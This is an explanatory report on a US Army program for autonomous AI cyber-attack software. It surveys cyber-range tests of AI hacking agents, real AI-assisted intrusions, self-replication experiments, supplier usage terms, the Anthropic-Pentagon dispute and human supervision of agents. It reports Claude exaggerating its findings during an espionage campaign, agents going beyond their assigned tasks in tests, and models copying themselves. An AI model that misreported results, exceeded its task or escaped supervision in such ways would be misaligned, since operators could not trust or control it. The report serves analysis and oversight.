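These omissions are weak evidence that the Army has ignored the problems. Papers for an early vendor event usually describe what the customer wants in general terms and leave companies to propose how to do it. Acceptance tests and performance figures normally go in the statement of work, which was still to come when the press reported on the program. The unpublished papers may also contain limits that The Intercept did not quote. Biddle expected the risk to depend on whether the Army could and would impose guardrails.

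## What AI agents can already do in computer networks

AI agents can already do the central part of what the Army has asked for. In tests, the strongest models move through simulated company networks and take control of the systems named in their instructions without human help. But most of these networks had no active defenders, and the tests did not cover several items on the Army's list, including work on air-gapped systems.

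Researchers measure this ability mainly with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attack and defense. The agent gets a goal and a starting point. An attack on a whole network takes many steps, and a failure at any of them can end it, so a range is usually a harder test than a single hacking puzzle.

### A hardened network with no planted route

The most demanding test with public results comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed every time.

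Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate parts for corporate work, management and research, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automatic protection on the machines. The models started with a network connection but no account at the company. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research part's Windows systems, without advising them how. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak route planted for models to find, so there is no fixed list of steps to count and each run is recorded only as a success or a failure.

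GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but was slower and more expensive, at 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence, but they do not establish the reliability an army would want from a weapon. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve runs. All the runs also used the same network, and a different one might be harder.

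The models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the systems in front of them, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. ECHOTRIBBLE would need this kind of ability because software that enters an adversary's network will encounter systems its developers did not expect.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking. The range had automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the result therefore cannot show whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage on a live network.

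A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the company's outer machines. This makes Zero Energy a weaker test of breaking in, but it matters less for ECHOTRIBBLE, because the Army's example begins with the software already on a laptop inside the network. Zero Energy's lack of cloud systems is a bigger gap, since the Army wants the software to work in the cloud too.

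AISI considers the result a lower bound because better scaffolding or a larger budget might improve it. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in its safety framework. Under that framework, a model can reach this level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results support OpenAI's rating.

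### How quickly the results changed

Two years earlier, models could barely begin such an attack. AISI compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. With a limit of 10 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the test.

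In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this range, which AISI calls The Last Ones. In a later round, it finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It also finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before. Militaries often attack industrial systems because they run physical equipment such as pumps.

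Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the leading US models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps. The best previous open-weight model had averaged 11.

A small difference in reliability at each step can produce a large difference in how often a model finishes the range. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at about 98.4% of steps to finish six attempts in ten, and about 93% to finish one in ten. The real steps are not equally hard, so these figures only illustrate the effect, but they help explain how models went from never finishing the range to finishing it most of the time within a few months.

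The Last Ones test also had no active defenders or security monitoring, The Decoder noted, and TechInformed reported that models were not penalized for commands that would have set off an alarm. A model could therefore do well while being far easier to detect than a covert mission would allow.

### Bigger networks, real software and active defenders

Academic experiments from 2026 used more varied networks and produced lower scores. *AgentCyberRange*, published in June, tested six AI systems on tasks that included eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines in all. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its Codex programming agent, completed 31.7% of the tasks that involved spreading from a first foothold, and 46.3% with more concrete hints. The paper concluded that AI systems were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". The Zero Energy results have since made that conclusion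 outdated for the strongest models, at least on an undefended network.

*RangeFactory* (2026) tests AI models on 287 chains of attacks across several machines, each in four versions that differ in the size of the surrounding network. GPT-5.6-Luna completed only 23.5% of the chains, even when the researchers named the services to attack and their known flaws. However, each model had only one attempt and one hour per task, while GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours for Zero Energy.

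In the paper's tests, success rates fell by about 10 percentage points from the smallest networks to the largest. All four models did much better when they had the detailed information about their targets. If the Army has good intelligence before a mission, its software could therefore be much more effective.

In other tests, Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra security goals on real products with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some of them in mobile systems and widely used software. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". The results on mobile systems are relevant to the iPad in the Army's example, though attacking a single device differs from spreading to it during a longer mission.

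AISI also let agents look for weaknesses in its own computing systems. For under £150 in model costs, one model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other people's work and data. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Basic alerts did not catch the agents. This is some of the better evidence on stealth because the systems were real, but an adversary's security team would presumably have more than basic alerts.

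*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the defense contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, makes the stronger claim that one leading model can carry out every stage of an attack on a real network. The company would benefit if the military bought more of these tools, so its claims are less trustworthy than AISI's. The paper's seven stages also end when the attacker controls the network, so the claim doesn't cover disabling or deleting anything.

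AI hacking agents can be tested against an active opponent. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), one AI model imitated five hacking groups on two test networks. An AI defender started half an hour before the attacker, watched the alerts and logs, and could block addresses, lock accounts and isolate services. The researchers recorded how many machines the attacker captured and how long the defender took to notice. The Army would need similar measurements to know whether ECHOTRIBBLE was stealthy.

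### Agents in real attacks

The best-known real case dates from September 2025. In November, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, for espionage against about 30 organizations and had broken into a small number of them. According to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers had passed off their requests to the model as authorized security testing.

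Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. These people chose the targets and approved the theft of data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*. The paper adds that some researchers doubt the campaign was as autonomous or successful as Anthropic reported. Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could use to check the percentage.

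Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated what it had found and claimed to have passwords that did not work. The hackers had to check its results, which slowed them down. Newer models may make fewer false claims. But ECHOTRIBBLE is supposed to send few reports and then delete itself, so its operators would have little chance to catch a false claim that it had neutralized a target.

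*Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (Markovic, 2026) summarizes a faster criminal case that Google described in September 2026. That spring, an attacker with access to an organization's cloud systems used them to run a group of agents. In less than six hours, the attacker planned, built and carried out a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials from third parties. The agents managed the search for weaknesses and fixed problems as they came up. The attacker still chose the goal and wrote the prompt and the agents' instructions.

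Google's analysts also found a server with a tool that organized more than 23,800 stolen credentials. Some government-linked activity was less advanced. One espionage group with ties to China used Google's Gemini to design a framework that would observe a target and choose its own next action. The group tried to build the framework but did not finish it, and Google disabled the accounts and other resources involved. The analysts said the cost of the best models and computing power was one of the main barriers for attackers. At $168 a run, cost would not be much of a barrier for the Army.

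On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers used frameworks that security testers had built for authorized work, often with cheap open-weight models. People still had to obtain and launch these tools. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reported that some attacks caused downtime, while others gave attackers a foothold that agents or people could use later.

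The NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and that the agents' tools gave them "no new capability". A week later, after the Zero Energy results, it published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two statements are compatible because the first describes what ordinary attackers were doing with easily available tools, and the second concerns what the newest models can do. A military program with access to the best models could have capabilities much closer to those in the second statement.

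### Models that copy themselves

Two experiments from 2025 tested whether AI models could copy themselves. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, by Pan, Dai, Fan and colleagues at Fudan University, reports that 11 of 32 AI systems made a separate, working copy of themselves when asked to. Some of the 11 used models with only 14 billion parameters, which can run on a good personal computer. The systems already had access to their own files, so they did not have to break into anything.

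In *RepliBench*, Black and colleagues at AISI split self-replication into parts, such as obtaining computing power, getting hold of a model's parameters, starting a copy elsewhere and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of 20 kinds of task. The models struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. The researchers concluded that these models could not yet replicate on their own in the real world. All five are now long out of date, so current models would probably do better.

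Even the smaller models in the Fudan experiment would be hard to send to every device on a network without anyone noticing. The cyber-range results better fit the other possible design, in which one model directs lightweight programs on many machines, because the model in those tests did not need to move. Neither the Fudan experiment nor the cyber-range tests covered the Army's laptop example as a whole.

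### The Army's list and the evidence

The table compares the main functions in the ECHOTRIBBLE papers with these tests and attacks. "None here" means that none of these tests or attacks covered the function, though the Army or its contractors may have tested it privately.

| Function | Where agents have shown it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Find a route through a network | Real and test networks | AISI's own systems; Zero Energy |
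| Work without a person directing each step | Real attacks, after people set the goal | The 2025 espionage campaign; Google's six-hour case |
| Adapt to an unfamiliar system | Mostly test networks | Zero Energy |
| Work from cloud systems | A real attack | Google's six-hour case |
| Copy itself | Tests with easy conditions | The Fudan experiment; *RepliBench* |
| Make a suitable copy for each kind of device | None here | |
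| Disable a target | Real attacks, but perhaps by accident | Downtime in the NCSC's cases |
| Avoid detection | Little evidence | Basic alerts at AISI |
| Run on a small, light model | Test networks, with much lower success | The Fudan experiment, for copying only |
| Follow predefined triggers | None here | |
| Work on an air-gapped system | None here | |
| Delete itself reliably | None here | |

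AI agents can probably disable a target, though the evidence is thin. Someone with administrative control of a computer can usually shut it down or delete its files, and the Astra models gained that control in Zero Energy. It is much less clear whether an agent would disable only the intended computer. The range tests rewarded models for reaching a goal, and AISI has separately reported agents going beyond their assigned task during such tests.

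Zero Energy had no internet access, but the Astra models almost certainly ran on servers outside the simulated network, because OpenAI does not release them for download. A connection would have carried their commands in and the results back, and a truly air-gapped network would have no such connection. The Army could run Kimi K3 inside an air-gapped network, but it succeeded in only one of ten attempts, which suggests that performance might fall substantially there. Even Kimi K3 is far too large for an ordinary laptop.

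Reliable self-removal would be easier to test. Engineers could let the software spread through a test network, wait for it to finish, and search every machine and backup for remaining copies. They would also need to test missions in which the software crashed, lost its connection or never found its target.

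## Which language models could run it

No public report names the language model that ECHOTRIBBLE would use. Biddle mentions Anthropic's Claude only as a general example, not as the Army's choice.

News accounts of CFIC's papers do not mention a model, a supplier or a place where a model would run. Stanciuc quotes a requirement that the tool operate in air-gapped and cloud systems, but the model could run somewhere else. Amazon Web Services attended the June event, but so did 28 other organizations.

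The Army's requirements still limit which models could run ECHOTRIBBLE. There has to be a computer that can run the model, and the model's supplier has to permit its use for autonomous hacking or be unable to prevent it.

### How much memory a model needs

A model runs quickly only if its parameters fit in a computer's working memory. The space they need is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. A common format uses two bytes per parameter, and engineers can compress this to about half a byte (four bits) with some loss of quality.

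The table applies this to a small model with 8 billion parameters and a very large one with a trillion. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026, has a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web.

| Model | At 2 bytes per parameter | At half a byte per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 1 trillion parameters | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |

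An ordinary laptop has about 16 GB of memory, and its operating system needs several GB of that, so the small model fits only when compressed. Even when compressed, the very large model would fill the memory of 31 such laptops.

The computer also has to store intermediate results for every token the model is taking into account. For Llama 3.1 8B, an older small model from Meta, these take up about 131 kilobytes per token. An agent with a record of 100,000 tokens of commands and results would need another 13 GB, so even the compressed model would no longer fit on the laptop. Engineers can shrink or discard the older part of the record, but the agent may then lose track of where it has been, which would make it harder for it to clean up after itself.

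A laptop could store a trillion-parameter model on a big disk and read in the parts it needs. Many very large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If a model used 40 billion, the laptop would read 20 GB per token, which would take about four seconds on a fast disk. A command of 500 tokens, including the model's reasoning, would take over half an hour.

A server with eight 80 GB AI chips could hold the compressed trillion-parameter model. The Army could put such a server in a data center or perhaps on a ship, but it could not run the model secretly on someone's laptop.

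### Three places to put the intelligence

In the most capable design, a commercial model would send instructions over a network to small programs on the adversary's machines. This would give the Army the hacking skill of the best models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer for download.

An agent that relies on a remote model has to exchange messages with it, and a defender might notice any of them. The best model in AISI's hardest test typically worked for about 15 hours. At one exchange a minute, an agent working that long would make 900. Such an agent would also fail on an air-gapped network. Moving the model from the supplier's servers to the Pentagon's own would solve neither problem, because the messages would still have to leave the adversary's network.

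The Army could put an open-weight model on the target network itself. The agent could then work behind an air gap, provided someone got it inside, without needing to send anything out. But a model small enough for a laptop would be much less capable, and it would still use enough memory and processing power that the owner might notice. A larger model would need a powerful computer on the adversary's network, which the Army could not count on finding. An adversary who found the software would also get the model, including any extra training the Army had given it. That is one reason a company that keeps its model's parameters secret would be reluctant to let the Army send the model out.

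The Army could also use the large model only before the mission, to study the available intelligence and write a plan that much simpler software would carry out alone. That software could be small and hard to detect, and it could work behind an air gap. Army testers could read the whole plan before releasing the software, which they cannot do when a model makes decisions during the mission.

However, a plan covers only what the planner expected. If a mission had ten decision points with three possible outcomes at each, a complete plan would need 3¹⁰, or 59,049, branches. Rules that cover many cases at once would shorten the plan, but the software still could not proceed in a situation they did not cover. Stuxnet worked roughly this way, with human planners who evidently knew a great deal about the equipment they were attacking. Planning in advance fits the "predefined triggers" in the Army's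 papers well, but fits "Self-Directed Behavior" and "Agentic" less well.

None of the three options meets all the requirements. The tool would most likely combine them, using a large model when it has a connection and falling back on a plan or a small model when it does not. This would fit the Army's reported wish for modular software. The tool would also be much more capable with a connection than without one, so a successful test online would be weak evidence of how it would perform on a mission offline.

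### What the suppliers allow

AI companies restrict their models in three main ways. They train the model to behave as they intend, which can include refusing some requests. They run safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. They also require customers to agree to a usage policy. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes all three for Claude.

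Military customers can get Claude Gov, a version of Claude with fewer restrictions, which the Pentagon began using in March 2025. It has a monitor that records risk scores for users' requests but can't intervene. Anthropic can't see the scores or directly observe what the Pentagon does with the model, so only the contract holds military users to its usage policy.

The table compares the companies' general terms, as of around the start of 2026, with what is known of their terms for the Pentagon.

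| Company | General terms | Terms for the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No unauthorized hacking, malware or weapons | Offensive cyber operations allowed; no lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans |
| OpenAI | No breaking into others' systems and no weapons; national security uses need OpenAI's approval | Lawful uses, through the cloud only; no mass domestic surveillance; limits on autonomous weapons |
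| Google | No malware or attacks on the security of others' services | Any lawful use, if its contracts follow the Pentagon's January 2026 policy |
| xAI | No illegal acts, serious harm to people or property, or weapons of mass destruction | All lawful uses, as Axios reported in February 2026 |

An ordinary customer who tried to build ECHOTRIBBLE would break the general terms of all four companies. The Army's position depends on its special terms, which have steadily become less restrictive. OpenAI removed a blanket ban on military use from its policies in January 2024. Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. That order would presumably cover ECHOTRIBBLE if the winning company supplies access to a model, so the effective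 limits would come from the law.

When OpenAI announced its agreement in February 2026, it said that it would provide its models only through the cloud and would run its own safety checks on them. The cloud condition matters more for this program than the agreement's limits on weapons. Unless the terms have changed, OpenAI's models could make decisions for an agent connected to the cloud, or write plans in advance, but the agent could not take them onto an air-gapped network. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the safety checks "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information published.

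Anthropic's entry is the most surprising in the table because the company is known for refusing the Pentagon, yet by January 2026 its terms for military customers explicitly permitted offensive cyber operations. Software that deletes files on a server is not lethal in itself, so ECHOTRIBBLE might have been acceptable under those terms. This would be less clear if the server ran a hospital's equipment or an air defense system, because disabling it could kill people. Anthropic objected that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the consequences of a mistake. The same objection applies to an agent that attacks computers with little oversight, though the consequences would usually be less serious.

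The companies also limit who can use their best hacking models. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations for defensive work under Project Glasswing. It now sells the same underlying model in two forms. According to its November announcement, Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI has a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, for customers it has vetted. These programs are mainly for defenders, and a military customer that wanted to use the models for attacks would need a separate arrangement.

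Governments can restrict access too. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed. Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, noted that the order effectively disabled the models for every customer. A tool that depended on one commercial model could suddenly lose it because of a decision unrelated to the Army.

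### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon and Anthropic worked together with little public friction until the fall of 2025, when they began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. Anthropic was already cleared for top secret work and had an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon now asked it to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

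On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. It refused, and on 27 February President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk and to bar military contractors from doing business with it (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). The label is for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on sensitive systems, and Congress wrote the rule with foreign enemies in mind.

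The Pentagon's main argument is that AI companies shouldn't decide how the military uses their models. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche of the Justice Department as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, made the point more carefully. It accepted that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but argued that a company whose product is part of a military system can't also keep a private veto over lawful operations. A Pentagon official said Anthropic had suggested that the military call the company in real time to ask for exceptions.

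The Pentagon also argued that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during a war. It has largely dropped this claim. Anthropic showed that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no contrary evidence. The remaining dispute was about trust. Fortune (2026) reported that government lawyers at a hearing on 30 July called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them.

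That argument is a problem for ECHOTRIBBLE. If the Pentagon can't evaluate Claude, it probably can't evaluate a rival's model either, and trusting the supplier would not fix a flaw that the supplier has not found. The Pentagon does test each new Claude model before approving it, using prompts that imitate real use. But it would have to rely on such tests far more for an agent that works with little oversight than for a tool whose output a person checks.

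Anthropic argues that it knows its models' weaknesses, that it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and that the government punished it for its opinions. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the punishment was unlawful retaliation. Among other evidence, she cited an email that a senior Pentagon official sent Amodei on 4 March, after the formal decision to label the company a risk, saying that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She also cited reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos in April. Lin struck down the label, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but she did not question the Pentagon's right to buy its AI from another company.

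But Hegseth had also labeled Anthropic a risk under a different law, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that label 2–1 on 25 September. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

For an agent working alone, a more serious worry than Anthropic deliberately disabling the model is that the model's training could lead it to refuse a task, without anyone at the company being involved. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. On an air-gapped network nobody could have helped, and a refusal halfway through a mission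 might leave copies of the software running with no one directing them. Testing for refusals before a mission is the sensible remedy, and any supplier's model would need that test.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes any US company to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

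Claude is unlikely to be chosen for ECHOTRIBBLE while the September ruling stands. The label that survived the ruling allows the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic from the contracts the label covers, even as a subcontractor. The five finalists presented their bids only 11 days after the ruling, when relying on Claude would have been an obvious weakness. Some contractors may avoid Claude even for writing ordinary code. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advise companies to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

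### Models that nobody can take back

An open-weight model avoids most of this dispute. Once the Army or its contractor has downloaded the parameters, the developer can't monitor, change or switch off that copy. The developer's separate safeguards apply only if the user installs them. The model may still refuse some tasks because of its training, but engineers can remove most refusals with further training at modest cost. They would then have to retest the model, since the further training might also change other behavior.

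The license is the developer's only remaining control over how the model is used, and some licenses allow any use. Apache 2.0, a common one, permits even military use, as long as people who pass the software on keep the legal notices. Mistral released Large 3, the predecessor of Large 4, under Apache 2.0 in December 2025. If Large 4 came with the same license, the Army could build it into a weapon without asking or telling Mistral.

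Meta's policy for its Llama models banned military uses until November 2024, when the company made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. Before then, researchers with ties to the Chinese military had published work that used a Llama model, and Meta could do little except call the use unauthorized. A license restrains a US contractor more than a foreign army because Meta could sue the contractor, which has a reputation and US assets to protect.

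Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released on 1 December 2026, came too late for the October bids. It might still suit a modular tool whose developers can replace the model later. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Amazon presents Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models. Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, but Congress has restricted the Pentagon's use of Chinese AI. A cautious buyer would also worry that a model's developer had trained in hidden behavior, which is very hard to find by testing.

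Ergo, the alternative, is weaker than the Chinese models and the best commercial ones. On Amazon's own coding test, it completed 65% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85% at ten times the cost. Coding performance is only a rough guide to hacking ability, but a gap that large would matter in a mission with many steps.

Using a model with open weights would free the Army from its suppliers but make its agent's decisions easier for an adversary to predict. An adversary that suspects the Army of using a particular model can download it, run it on a copy of its own network and see which routes it tends to take. Extra training by the Army would make these predictions less accurate. With a commercial model, the adversary could study only the version sold to the public.

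## Who would supervise the agents

If ECHOTRIBBLE runs on an open-weight model, the Army would have to do any supervising. No known paper names the soldiers who would do it. The 780th Brigade is the most likely choice because it already carries out offensive operations, but that is a guess. The supervisors' power would depend mostly on whether they had a connection to the software.

### Approving, watching or letting go

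People can control an AI agent in three main ways. They can approve each action before the agent takes it, which the military calls having a human "in the loop". They can watch the agent act and stop it if necessary, which puts the human "on the loop". Or they can set conditions in advance and let the agent act on its own. Many people call this "out of the loop", although a person still chose the conditions.

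A mission can combine different levels of supervision. Operators might let an agent find its own way through a network but require it to wait for approval before it disables anything.

Approving every action is slow. If an agent proposed 900 actions over 15 hours and an operator spent a minute on each, the mission would take twice as long. The operator would probably also stop reading carefully well before the last proposal.

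Watching is faster, but it works only if the operator gets recent information and has a reliable way to stop the agent. Suppose an agent acts once a minute and reports every six hours. On average, the operator would learn of a mistake three hours and 180 actions later. If the agent had copied itself, the order to stop would have to reach every copy.

The "predefined triggers" in the Army's papers are conditions set in advance. "Minimal human oversight" is less specific. It rules out having an operator approve every action, but an operator could still approve the most important ones or check on the software occasionally. The software is reportedly required to send as few messages as possible, which gives the operator fewer chances to do either.

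No message could get in or out of an air-gapped network, so nobody outside could watch the software or approve its actions. The Army could control it only by setting conditions in advance, which could include a time limit. Requiring approval before the software neutralizes a target would be a sensible safeguard on a connected network, but on an air-gapped one the approval could never arrive. The Army therefore can't require approval for every attack and also use ECHOTRIBBLE against air-gapped targets.

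### The military case for autonomy

Army officials made their fullest public argument for autonomous agents after an exercise with technology companies. The US Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a half-day exercise at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026, the second of its kind, with 14 executives from companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They discussed an imagined 2027 crisis in the Indo-Pacific that had grown into a cyber war against US military networks.

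Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said in Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* that the adversary in this scenario used AI to launch "salvo after salvo of attacks" that kept adapting to the Army's defenses. He thought the attacks were arguably too fast for human defenders. In August he told an AFCEA conference that the scenario involved "thousands of autonomous cyber attacks at us simultaneously".

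Eubank, ARCYBER's commander, said after the exercise that telling people to "patch faster" was unrealistic. He asked how AI could get the Army to a place where "we're not limited by human speed anymore". "It's not just about augmenting the human," he said in Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, adding that otherwise "we're going to be more behind than we believe".

The exercise is weak evidence that attacks will be this fast, because the organizers wrote the speed into the scenario. It was also a seminar in which executives offered suggestions, not a detailed simulation. The six-hour criminal campaign that Google described is better evidence, since it really happened.

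Officials told Axios that the exercise was about securing the Army's own networks, not offensive use. However, the argument from speed can also apply to offense. If an adversary's AI defenders can find and remove an intruder within minutes, software that waits for an American operator to approve its next step may be removed before the operator responds. The Army might also want to disable dozens of radars in the minutes before an air strike, too many for a few operators to handle one at a time. But an attacker can usually choose when to begin and may spend months inside a network beforehand, so most offensive missions probably need speed less than defense does.

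The argument from disconnected targets fits ECHOTRIBBLE much better. No operator can direct software on an air-gapped network, however much skill or time they have. The Army can set conditions in advance, attack the target some other way, or leave it alone. Soldiers already use weapons they can't recall, such as artillery shells. But a shell lands within minutes and within a known distance, while software that copies itself could keep moving for weeks.

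Even where a connection exists, using it can reveal the intruder. If each message had a one in 1,000 chance of alerting a defender, independently of the others, an agent that sent 900 messages would have about a 59% chance of being noticed, compared with 0.5% for an agent that sent five. The true chance per message is unknown and would vary from network to network, but the risk gives the Army a reason to limit messages, which would mean giving up some supervision.

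The military also has too few skilled operators. In slides for the Senate, U.S. Cyber Command said its best people often left for private companies after their first tour and training struggled to keep up with new threats. Eubank told DefenseScoop in August that creating and training agents was "the fastest, easiest, smartest, best way to augment the workforce". An ARCYBER captain quoted by the U.S. Army similarly said that NimbusAI, a defensive tool, "empowers one analyst to act as many".

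In October, according to Ceder, Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. The comparison comes from one general and lacks details of the task or the quality of the result. If it is roughly right, checking the agents' work could become the new bottleneck. A shortage of operators is a good reason to use agents, but it also leaves fewer people who can supervise them.

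The last argument is that rivals are building the same tools. Eubank said that "good people and bad people" everywhere were learning AI and that the US should stay ahead of them. In a public summary of its plan to rebuild its forces, U.S. Cyber Command wrote that its old way of preparing them made it harder to adopt AI and to keep up with Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two hacking groups that the US government links to China. There is some evidence that rivals are interested in autonomy too. A China-linked group used Google's Gemini to design a framework that would choose its own next action, though the framework was unfinished. But competition with rivals is a stronger argument for building capable agents than for leaving them unsupervised, because an agent that attacks the wrong system gives the US no advantage.

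Pugh suggested that the Army might accept more risk from autonomous agents in a conflict than in peacetime, and Eubank told his staff to work out a "risk acceptance continuum" for agents. Eubank said he had written down 19 lessons from the exercise and that "none of them are a product". He saw ARCYBER's main task as deciding how much risk to accept.

A speaker in GovCIO Media's *CYBERCOM 2.0 Seeks to ‘Deny Adversaries Freedom of Maneuver’* warned that the technology would come "long before we have the tactics, techniques and procedures to use it". She wanted the Pentagon to write rules of engagement before it fully deployed new capabilities.

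### Project IKE and the automation of planning

The military has automated parts of offensive cyber operations before, but left the decision to attack to people. The best documented example is Project IKE, which began in 2012 as Plan X, a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Center for Public Integrity described it in about 2020, when the Pentagon was spending $27 million a year on it.

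Before IKE, military hackers planned operations on whiteboards and passed handwritten notes to a central desk. IKE tracked every keystroke of about 200 people in Cyber Command's operations center in Maryland and could run several programs in a row automatically. It was also supposed to give commanders one number for a proposed attack's chance of success and another for its risk of collateral damage, such as destroying civilian networks connected to the target.

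These numbers addressed a problem that had frustrated Edward Cardon, who led the Army's cyber forces from 2013 to 2016. When Cardon asked for permission to attack, he had to admit how much he didn't know, and the answer was often no. He said that IKE "categorized risk" in a way that gave him "a pretty good level of confidence".

The Center for Public Integrity reported that a commander who saw a high chance of success could feasibly let IKE proceed without further human intervention, but that this option was not yet in use. Several sources told its reporter that IKE was nearly able to perform many of its functions without people. The reporter thought the big question was whether officials would allow it to.

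The person making the decision still relied on the machine. Ben Buchanan, then a professor at Georgetown University, warned that the numbers from such systems "aren't always right" and that people are tempted to trust them because they come from a computer. A commander who approves an attack because a screen shows a 2% risk of collateral damage has good control only if the 2% is accurate.

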